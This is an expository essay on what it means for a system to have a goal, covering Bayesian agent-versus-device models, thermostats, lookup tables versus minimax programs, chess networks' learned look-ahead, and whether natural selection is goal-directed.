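Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the counting with a probability. They compare devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, with agents, which usually choose the best action for some utility function. If the two kinds of description start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

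P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, averaged over all the agents under consideration. M_d is the same average over devices. Both averages are weighted. For example, a candidate whose description is ℓ bits long can have a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

They apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A thrown stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it takes that path instead of another, so its motion is easier to predict with Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". There is a strong case for describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without search, in terms of a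 goal, because the alternative is a huge list of numbers.

The experiments use a simpler system, a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path. A device's next move depends on its last move and on whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations and, with four possible moves in each, 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Devices and agents may both sometimes deviate from their usual choice.

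The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the path. A lower value means a better prediction.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
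| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

On a further path, the triangle changed its target partway, and the agent description won only when the model allowed for such changes.

These verdicts match intuition, but the probability measures confidence that a system has a goal, not how goal-directed the system is. For the straight path, the costs differ by 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are about e^6.85, or 940 to 1. For the wandering path, the odds are nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the inefficiency. A long path also provides more evidence than a short one.

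Pure chance gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, so the negative log-probability of the random path's 100 steps is 100 × log 4 = 138.6. Chance therefore describes this path better than either a device or an agent does, but the formula allows only those two explanations. MEG avoids this mistake by comparing a goal with chance.

The path along the walls raises another doubt. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they think the temptation fades once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". This is essentially Bennett's argument. The experiment does not test it, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals an agent could have.

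### An illustrative calculation

The following example applies the weights of 2^−ℓ to thermostats, using invented description lengths. It assumes that the rule and the goal both predict everything the thermostat does, so that only their lengths matter:

odds of agent to device = 2^(length of rule − length of goal)

Suppose each new means of control adds 10 bits to the rule, which has to specify when to use it, but 1 bit to the goal-based description, which only has to mention that it exists.

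| Means of control | Rule | Goal | Odds in favour of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 40 bits | 40 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Boiler and air conditioner | 50 bits | 41 bits | 512 to 1 |
| Boiler, air conditioner, blinds and windows | 70 bits | 43 bits | About 134 million to 1 |

Each new means strengthens the case for a goal, both in the odds and in Bennett's verdict. Before any are added, the odds are even, whereas Bennett concludes that there is no goal.

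The calculation doesn't count the bits needed to turn a goal into behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents have this ability, but a device could also contain a program that works out how to achieve a goal. If that program takes 20 bits, the device description of the last thermostat needs at most 43 + 20 = 63 bits, and the odds fall to at most 2²⁰, or about a million to one, however many means of control one adds. This limit comes from allowing devices that plan, which most people would call agents.

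Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this limit by also penalizing devices for computing time, but note that almost everything might then look like an agent, because agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning. They propose penalizing the goal's length twice, with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. The simple thermostat's rule takes almost no time to run, so its odds would go from even to about a trillion to one against a goal. The even odds therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to thermostats.

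### The observer's language and knowledge

The lengths also depend on the language the descriptions are written in. An engineer's programming language might have a ready-made command for keeping one quantity close to another. If this shortened the goal description by 10 bits, the simple thermostat's odds would become 1,024 to 1 in favour of a goal. Evidence usually reduces such biases by favouring the description that predicts better, but both descriptions of the thermostat make the same predictions, so watching it for longer will never correct the bias.

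Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, and say that the weights could also depend on an observer's background knowledge and computing power. Filan's complaint about Yudkowsky's requirement applies to that version too, since knowing a program's source code should not make its goal disappear. The complaint applies less to the version based only on length, because having a copy of a long program does not make the program shorter.

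Dennett discusses the same worry using Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. The Martians would see us as engineers see thermostats. Dennett replies that they would still miss something objective. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In 1971 he had said that whether something is an intentional system is relative to whoever is predicting it. By 1981 he insisted that the success or failure of the intentional stance is a matter of fact, even though people can choose whether to take it.

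Bennett also makes the goal independent of what anyone knows. Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal would lose its goals if somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answered that the animal's goals depend on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Both replies explain how a person could still have goals even if someone could predict their behaviour perfectly, but they do less to show that a simple thermostat has one. A metal strip and a digital sensor can control a boiler equally well, and a Martian who ignored this would miss a real pattern. But "the switch closes at 66 degrees" describes that pattern without mentioning a goal.

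### The blue-minimizing robot

The thermostat's two descriptions lead to different predictions when something interferes with its sensor. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Yvain, applies this kind of test to a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings, and fires at any area where the blue in the camera image exceeds a threshold. An observer would say its goal is to destroy blue objects.

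Someone then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram every time and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. When someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, it does not resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Yvain adds a human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's actions but not change them. This intelligence understands holograms, but the robot keeps shooting at them.

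One could still attribute a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, such as minimizing whatever looks blue to its present camera, except for holograms. Yvain compares this to overfitting a curve. In his view, the robot executes a behaviour and does not maximize anything. If there was a goal, it belonged to whoever built the robot, and may have been to attack enemies in blue uniforms.

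In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a second robot with the same behaviour. This one chooses its actions by their consequences, but it models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and expects any blue cell it shoots to change colour, so it would also fire at the hologram. A system that fires at holograms may therefore still have a goal, but a mistaken model of the world. One could tell the two robots apart by offering them another way to remove blue, such as a bucket of paint, provided the second robot's model covered paint. Only the second robot could choose to use it, because the first robot's fixed program has no instruction for doing so.

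The simple thermostat resembles the fixed program. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater without any sign of surprise. It does not predict the results of its actions, search for better ones or learn from what happens. They still call its behaviour a little like wanting, because it steers the house back to a narrow range of temperatures from many conditions. A rolling rock doesn't steer this way, but if it kept changing course to avoid ravines, they would begin to say that it "wanted" to reach the bottom of the mountain.

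They treat learning as the next step up, and illustrate it with a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and goes in to inspect it. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that if he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Bennett thinks that an animal could have goals without learning if it had a large enough stock of fixed, well-suited responses, although he doubts that such animals exist.

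### Does a matter of degree settle it?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people who work on AI stop asking whether a system is an agent and ask how far it makes sense to treat it as one. The question about the thermostat then no longer needs a yes or no answer. This doesn't settle the disagreement between Dennett and Bennett, who already agree that the matter is one of degree. Dennett puts the thermostat at the low end of the scale, while Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replies that things can "fall right off the bottom end".

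The available scales also measure different things. Suppose a thermostat can only switch on or off, and a utility function rewards moving the room towards the set point. If it always switches correctly, it gets MEG's maximum of 0.69 per decision and does as well as the mouse that always finds the cheese. Comparing description lengths gives even odds, and Bennett's test gives the thermostat no credit. A thermostat with many means of control would score higher on Bennett's scale, but it might score lower per decision on MEG if it sometimes chose the wrong one.

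Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept this and reply that the fit is an objective fact, but people would still have to choose the model. As Abel and colleagues note, people even have to choose what counts as part of the thermostat, and the device on the wall can't regulate the temperature without a boiler.

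Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* examines a definition that counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans. This definition excludes the bottle cap, as its proposers intended, and also the thermostat. Demski objects that it also excludes much more powerful systems that steer towards an outcome without comparing alternatives.

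## Do a lookup table and a chess engine that make the same moves share a goal?

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly and always make the same moves. One uses minimax, a procedure that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a lookup table that lists the move to make in every position. Shah thinks that intuitively only the minimax program is driven by a goal.

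Shah explains the difference by reversing the rules, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The minimax program takes the rules as an input, so it plays the new game perfectly. The table still completes a row whenever it can, so it loses to almost anyone. One could reply that the table's goal was always to follow its entries, but he suggests that such a strange and complicated goal may not count.

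A definition based only on how the two programs play under the ordinary rules must classify them the same way. MEG gives them the same score because it depends on a system's policy, and their policies are identical. A behavioural definition can distinguish them if it also covers what they would do under other rules. Because only the minimax program compares moves, a mechanistic definition can distinguish them even under the ordinary rules.

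MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure. They note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that experimenters might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behavior by changing its circumstances, as Shah does when he reverses the rules.

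### What does the change of rules test?

Shah's result depends on where the program stores the rules. If a programmer wrote "three in a row wins" into the minimax program itself, the program would keep searching for three in a row after the rules changed, and would lose as the table does. But a table with an extra column for the rules could list one set of moves for the ordinary game and another for the reversed game.

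| Program | Does it search? | Does it play the reversed game well? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax that takes the rules as an input | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax with the rules written in | Yes | No |
| Table of positions | No | No |
| Table of positions and rules | No | Yes |

Passing the test therefore shows only that information about the rules reaches the program and affects its moves. Failing it is also hard to interpret, because a program whose goal was to get three in a row would still try to do so under the new rules and lose as a result.

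A better test would keep that goal the same and change the circumstances, for example by starting the game with two noughts already on the board. The minimax program with the rules built in could search from this position as from any other, while a table of ordinary positions would have no entry for it.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, made both kinds of change in chess. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, but the aim is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, cannot play Horde because Black's aim is not checkmate, but a modified version called Fairy-Stockfish can.

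Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to reproduce the moves that Stockfish rated best in about 528 million positions. It then played tournaments against five deliberately weakened engines. The network finished third of the six players in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Even so, about 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, and it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours.)

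So Stockfish, which Mészáros and colleagues call goal-driven, cannot handle a change that its imitator can partly handle. This is weak evidence that the imitator has the goal of winning at Horde. Capturing pawns is usually good in ordinary chess, so a network that copies Stockfish's captures will win some games as Black without representing Horde's aim. The imitator also failed on more extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, where it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions.

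The phrase "the same system in a new situation" is unclear for the minimax program with the rules written in. If someone edits the line that defines a win, the result could be the same program playing a new game, or a different program. Either way, the edit is small, while converting the table means rewriting a large share of its entries. Flint calls this retargetability, and it is a reason to say that the minimax program contains a goal as a separate part, even though the program fails Shah's test.

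### How large is the table?

A table for noughts and crosses is small. Each of the nine squares can be empty or contain a nought or a cross, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 of them can occur in a game, and about 4,500 of those still require a move.

Each of a chessboard's 64 squares can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which makes 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. Most are illegal, but estimates of the number of legal positions are above 10⁴⁴. A lookup table with 10⁴⁴ entries would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years to write out at a trillion entries a second.

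Even that table would not play perfectly, because a chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained receives only the current position, and opponents easily draw against it by repetition. To avoid this weakness, a table would have to include the game's history as well as the current position, which would make it far larger.

Because a complete chess table could never be built, someone trying to detect goals can infer that a strong chess program works out its moves somehow. But a definition has to state what makes something goal-directed. If a complete chess table would have no goal, then making winning moves is not enough to have a goal, whether or not anyone could build the table. Intuitions about an object that could never exist may be unreliable, but a table for noughts and crosses would fit in a small book, and it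 raises the same question.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same answers, usually with many more states. For example, checking whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1 takes 11 states with a nondeterministic automaton and 1,024 with a deterministic one.

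The essay calls a machine *behaviourally* nondeterministic if its inputs and outputs are more simply described as nondeterministic, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if it actually works nondeterministically. By analogy, a complete chess table would be behaviourally goal-directed, because "make the best move" is a much shorter description than the list of entries, but it would not be mechanistically goal-directed.

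### Block's conversation machine

The best-known argument from lookup tables concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything someone types. Defining intelligence as a capacity avoids some familiar objections, because a paralysed person, or a clever person who pretends to be stupid, still has the capacity to reply sensibly.

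Block points out that people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. He imagines a large team that records every one in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers".

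Block argues that a machine designed by people could still have intelligence of its own if they gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and recorded it. He also accepts that Martians with internal processes very different from ours could be intelligent, since his argument excludes only the kind of process that his machine uses.

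Block's argument is a problem for definitions based on what a system would do in changed circumstances. Shah's table fails when the rules change because it has no entries for the new game. Block argues that a robot's senses could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so a table could in principle contain a response to every sequence of them. A robot controlled by such a table would respond to new rules, broken tools and blocked paths just as a person would. Anyone who denies that the robot has goals must therefore base the denial on how it produces its behaviour.

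*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If the reply depends on the machine eventually giving a response that reveals this, Block can answer that the programmers could prepare it for a conversation of any given length.

A defender of a behavioural definition of goals could also accept that the robot has goals. Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and a system can have goals without being intelligent. Assuming that a chess lookup table wants to win would help an opponent predict its moves, no matter who worked them out. Dennett's definition could therefore attribute a goal to the table even if the intelligence belonged entirely to its programmers.

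### Does the goal belong to whatever made the table?

One of Shah's readers suggested that the goal lies in the process that created the table, since somebody had to work out the moves before anyone could list them. This adapts an argument by Yudkowsky about consciousness and giant lookup tables. Shah agreed that some goal or specification must have picked out this behaviour from all the possible ones, but added that it need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

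This makes the goal depend on the table's history. If someone filled in a table by rolling dice and, by coincidence, every entry matched the minimax program's move, the table would play exactly as well as one copied from the program, even though nobody aimed at good play. The difference in history may matter for deciding who is responsible for the moves, but not for predicting them.

Block describes a person, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to the other. He seems to play brilliantly against both, but his moves are not evidence of his intelligence, and they lead toward checkmate only because the grandmasters are trying to win.

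Shah originally held that agents which only follow another agent are not goal-directed themselves, and this view fits Jones well. A reader objected to applying it to approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly. The reader said that doing what someone else likes seemed to be a goal like any other, and that excluding it seemed an arbitrary, ad hoc fix. Shah came to broadly agree and said he would no longer call such agents "not goal-directed", though he still saw an important difference in an AI that pursues other agents' goals.

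The revision is convincing for approval-directed agents, because they choose actions by their expected results. It is less convincing for Jones, because copying someone's actions, unlike adopting their goal, gives a system no reason to find new ways to achieve that goal. If one grandmaster fell ill, Jones would have no idea what to play, whereas an assistant who shared the grandmaster's goal would look for a good move.

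A trained imitator is a harder case, because it can continue without the agent it copied. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a transformer trained only to predict the moves in a large collection of games came to play better than any player in the collection. They explain that it averaged out the players' individual mistakes and combined their different strengths. Block's remark about the pun does not apply to this network, because its overall play is better than anything its sources could produce.

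Language models first learn in much the same way, by predicting text that people wrote for their own purposes. A model might continue a grandmaster's commentary with good advice and a beginner's with bad advice. It is hard to find a goal behind both other than predicting text. But within a single continuation of the grandmaster's commentary, a reader may predict the text well by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. On Shah's revised view, one could say that the model temporarily pursues the grandmaster's goal. Following the comparison with Jones, one could check whether the model can find a new way to win when the familiar moves are unavailable.

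Developers usually then train language models with rewards for results, such as code that passes its tests, so the models no longer only imitate. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on its text output would reveal little about its goals, for the same reason that MEG has to leave out a robot's twitches. To apply MEG to a language model, someone would have to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether the code runs.

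### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that resembles Shah's test. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

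Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, on ice. The mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it intends only a quarter of the time. The two chances then swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left to end up on the right.

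Kenton and colleagues use this idea in a procedure for discovering agents. The experimenter changes one feature at a time, such as how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is, and observes whether the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes. The system must have a chance to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials.

To separate goals from means, the experimenter also cuts connections between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means. The procedure provably identifies the decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

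By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy stops adapting once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

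The same reasoning applies to lookup tables, though Kenton and colleagues do not discuss them. A table for noughts and crosses is not an agent by itself, but it is part of one if whoever compiled it would have written different entries for different rules. This makes the suggestion from Shah's reader more precise. The table that somebody filled in by rolling dice is not an agent even when its origin is included, because the dice would have fallen the same way under any rules.

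But the criterion also seems to exclude some programs that search. A minimax program with the rules written in would not adapt if its moves had different effects, so it has the same status as the table. Stockfish would also fail by itself, because its developers would have to adapt it to Horde. Kenton and colleagues could accept this, because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. People who treat chess engines as the clearest artificial example of goal-directedness may find it harder to accept.

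Whether a table with a column for the rules passes depends on how one models it. It passes if the rules are a background feature that an experimenter can change, because changing them changes how the table chooses moves. If the rules are another input, like the board position, the table's way of choosing never changes, and it fails. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand the variables that describe the situation's mechanisms, and that the criterion gives only a yes or no answer.

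### Predicting the win without the move

Chess engines became the standard positive case because people can predict that an engine will win without predicting how. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. The usual formula turns the difference into an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

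1 / (1 + 10^(−208/400)) = 0.77.

Stockfish should therefore score about 77% against Leela. This forecast uses no information about the moves, whereas anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish. But we could forecast the results of a complete chess lookup table equally well, so such forecasts cannot show that an engine has a goal and the table does not.

People also attribute narrower aims to chess programs. Dennett recounts a programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful description of the program's play, although nothing stored in the program corresponded to such a thought. The program would have this goal under Dennett's definition, but not under one that requires each goal to be explicitly represented inside the system.

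The goal of getting the queen out early might still be a poor guide to the program's play in other circumstances. Suppose the program develops its queen early only because it favours positions in which its pieces attack many squares. If the rules let the queen move only one square at a time, the program would probably bring out other pieces instead. That goal would then fail to predict the program's moves, while the goal of winning might still predict them fairly well.

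### Strong play without explicit search

Stockfish and IBM's Deep Blue choose moves by minimax search, with shortcuts that skip unpromising lines. Neural networks can now play well without this kind of search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks with up to 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. The largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. They also played well in positions that were not in their training data, so they were not just retrieving stored answers.

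*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this work as distilling a search algorithm into a transformer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a similar idea "cached optimization" and leaves open how much of it rules of thumb can contain.

The phrase "without search" can be misleading, because a player that scores every legal move and chooses the best still compares its options, even though it does not explicitly look further ahead. It therefore meets a definition that requires a system to compare possible actions, but perhaps not one that requires it to compare plans. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained is closer to a lookup table, since it maps a position directly to probabilities for the next move.

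A network might also look ahead internally even though nobody programmed it to. Leela's policy network suggests moves, and Leela's search uses these suggestions to decide which continuations to explore. The network learns to predict which moves this search will favour, so it too is a kind of imitator. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network with the search turned off.

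They found that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Altering its internal activity on the squares involved in those future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. In positions where the network found a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

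*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers alternative lines, though this look-ahead varied greatly with the position. The results show that the network does more than match positions to moves, but not that it carries out a general search like Stockfish's.

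### When the network finds the winning move and rejects it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that finding such look-ahead is not enough to predict what the network will do. They converted the activity at each of the network's 15 layers into a move, as if the calculation had stopped there. In many puzzles with one clearly best move, an intermediate layer gave that move but the final layer gave a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

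The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In one puzzle, removing a single connection that carried information about a later move reduced the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. But the final layers favoured safe play, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

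*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) found a similar failure in a newer Leela network. The network assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that gave immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The paper traced this error to the excessive weight the network gave to a defensive consideration involving another pawn. It also found that the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, so it compares them very differently from a program that examines one line after another.

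A mechanistic definition that only requires look-ahead towards a win would count the network as pursuing a win even in the forgotten puzzles, where it rejects the winning move. To avoid this, the definition must also require that the look-ahead control what the system does.

Other evidence counts against saying instead that the network's goal is to play safely. The network also estimates who will win from a position, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move it chose. Training did not favour safety in these positions either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They conclude that the preference for safety probably works well in most positions and carries over to these rare ones, where it is a mistake.

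With enough search, the complete engine plays the winning moves that its policy network rejects. Whether Leela is pursuing a win in these positions therefore depends partly on whether "Leela" means the network alone or the network with its search.

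## Does evolution have a goal?

Natural selection produced organisms by keeping good responses and discarding bad ones, as did the process that produced the table of chess moves. If the table's goal lies in whatever produced it, the goals of organisms may lie in natural selection. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) describes this as a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things.

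Some of these structures suit their ends very well. The physician William Harvey said that he got the idea of blood circulation by wondering why veins have one-way valves. An engineer who fitted valves to a pipe would have a plan, but no part of an ancestral population contained a plan of a valve or compared it with alternatives. Natural selection is also hard to locate, because it consists of births and deaths across a whole population and many generations. As with Flint's tree, no separate part does the optimizing.

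### The orthodox verdict

The orthodox view in biology is that organisms are goal-directed but evolution is not. Biologists developed this view partly in response to a rival theory that life directs its own evolution towards greater complexity, and perhaps towards humanity. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, describe how many biologists and philosophers came to believe this theory after Darwin. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy". Okasha explains that he did so to separate the purposiveness of organisms, which science could accept, from the idea that evolution follows a plan.

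*The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) defines a goal-directed process as one directed by a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that leads the process to an endpoint. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so the definition doesn't require future events to cause present ones. DNA fully specifies some programs, while experience completes others. For example, a gosling's program makes it follow a parent, but the gosling learns after hatching which object to follow.

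Mayr denies that evolution has a goal because he finds no program behind it. He says the same of a river that flows into the ocean, which has an endpoint but no program. He accepts that natural selection is "an optimization process", but says it has no definite goal and starts over in each generation. Selection often leads to extinction, and the traits it favours change so often that lineages keep changing direction.

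### Nagel's objections

Nagel's counterexample to the program view is the knee reflex. The nervous system makes the leg kick after a tap below the kneecap, yet the kick doesn't seem to aim at anything. Suppes reports that Nagel thought the reflex lacked the persistence that a goal requires. Mayr replies that some reflexes do have goals, such as closing the eyelid when something approaches the eye, while the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant side effect of certain nerves. His reply is plausible, but it distinguishes the two reflexes by their usefulness, so having a program is no longer enough to make a behavior goal-directed.

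Nagel's other example is a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed. Mayr excludes processes that run automatically under natural laws, such as the cooling of hot iron. Nagel argued that this would exclude clocks too, because a clock runs automatically as its spring unwinds. By 1992 Mayr had decided that human artefacts are only analogues of goal-directed things. But he also says that the origin of a program is irrelevant, which suggests that a computer running one should still qualify.

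To conclude that evolution has no goal because it has no program, Mayr needs to assume that nothing has a goal without a program. The clock is a possible exception. The knee reflex matters less for this question because it suggests only that something can have a program without a goal.

Okasha doubts that the genome is a program, since the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings. He suggests that goal-directed processes might instead share an inner representation of the goal. Mayr's conclusion about evolution would still hold under this definition, because nothing in a population represents where the population is heading. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) objects to including any mechanism in the definition, because biologists should be free to discover whether, for example, genes or learning direct a bird's song. Mayr allows for programs with gaps,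 which could cover learned song. The objection is stronger for evolution, where requiring a program settles the question before anyone examines what selection does.

### Does selection maximize fitness?

Suppose that 1% of the bacteria in a large population carry a variant that gives them 10% more descendants per generation. If p is the proportion of carriers, the proportion in the next generation is

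p′ = 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p)

Half the population carries the variant after about 48 generations, and 99% after about 96. Average fitness rises from 1.001 to 1.099, where an ordinary bacterium has a fitness of 1. If an accident killed most of the carriers, the variant would spread again. The population therefore meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system as long as conditions stay the same.

The geneticist R. A. Fisher published a result in 1930 that seems to generalize this, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its modern interpretation,

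rise in average fitness due to selection = genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

The variance here is the part that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes. When half the bacteria carry the variant, this variance is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so fitness rises by 0.0025 / 1.05, or about 0.0024, in one generation. Because a variance is never negative, selection by this measure never lowers fitness.

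However, the theorem treats the effects of genes as constant and leaves out every other change. Suppose taller trees get more light and leave more seeds. Selection makes the forest taller, but each tree then has taller neighbours, so the average tree gets no more light than before and spends more wood on its trunk. The theorem counts the gain from genes for height but omits the loss caused by taller neighbours. It also covers only one generation at a time, so it does not show that a population will end up well adapted.

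According to Robert Wilson's review, Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) concludes that there is no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that Okasha's warning about the theorem misses its importance. For Gardner, the theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximizing its own fitness as its goal. When relatives interact, a modified version makes the goal inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives' reproduction. Gardner's interpretation gives a goal to the organism, but not to selection.

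### A gene that spreads by doing harm

A parent normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to half its offspring. In meiotic drive, a gene biases this process so that more than half the offspring inherit it. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that disrupts the production of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. Males with this variant produce far fewer viable sperm, but all of them carry it.

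A simpler, invented case shows how such a gene can lower a population's fitness. Suppose that a driver on an ordinary chromosome passes to 90% of the offspring of any parent with one copy. Parents with no copy have a fitness of 1, those with one copy 0.8, and those with two copies 0.6. When the driver is rare, 100 parents with one copy together leave 160 offspring instead of 200, and 144 of these inherit the driver. So 100 copies of the driver become 144, while 100 copies of the ordinary gene in unaffected parents remain 100.

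With p as the driver's share of all copies of the gene, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1.44 − 0.84p) / (1 − 0.4p)

where 1 − 0.4p is the average fitness of the population.

| Generation | Driver's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.996 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.976 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.869 |
| 15 | 93% | 0.629 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.600 |

If a fitness of 1 kept the population's size constant, the population now shrinks by 40% each generation. Fisher's theorem still holds, because differences in fitness between organisms work against the driver throughout, but the driver's unfair transmission outweighs them.

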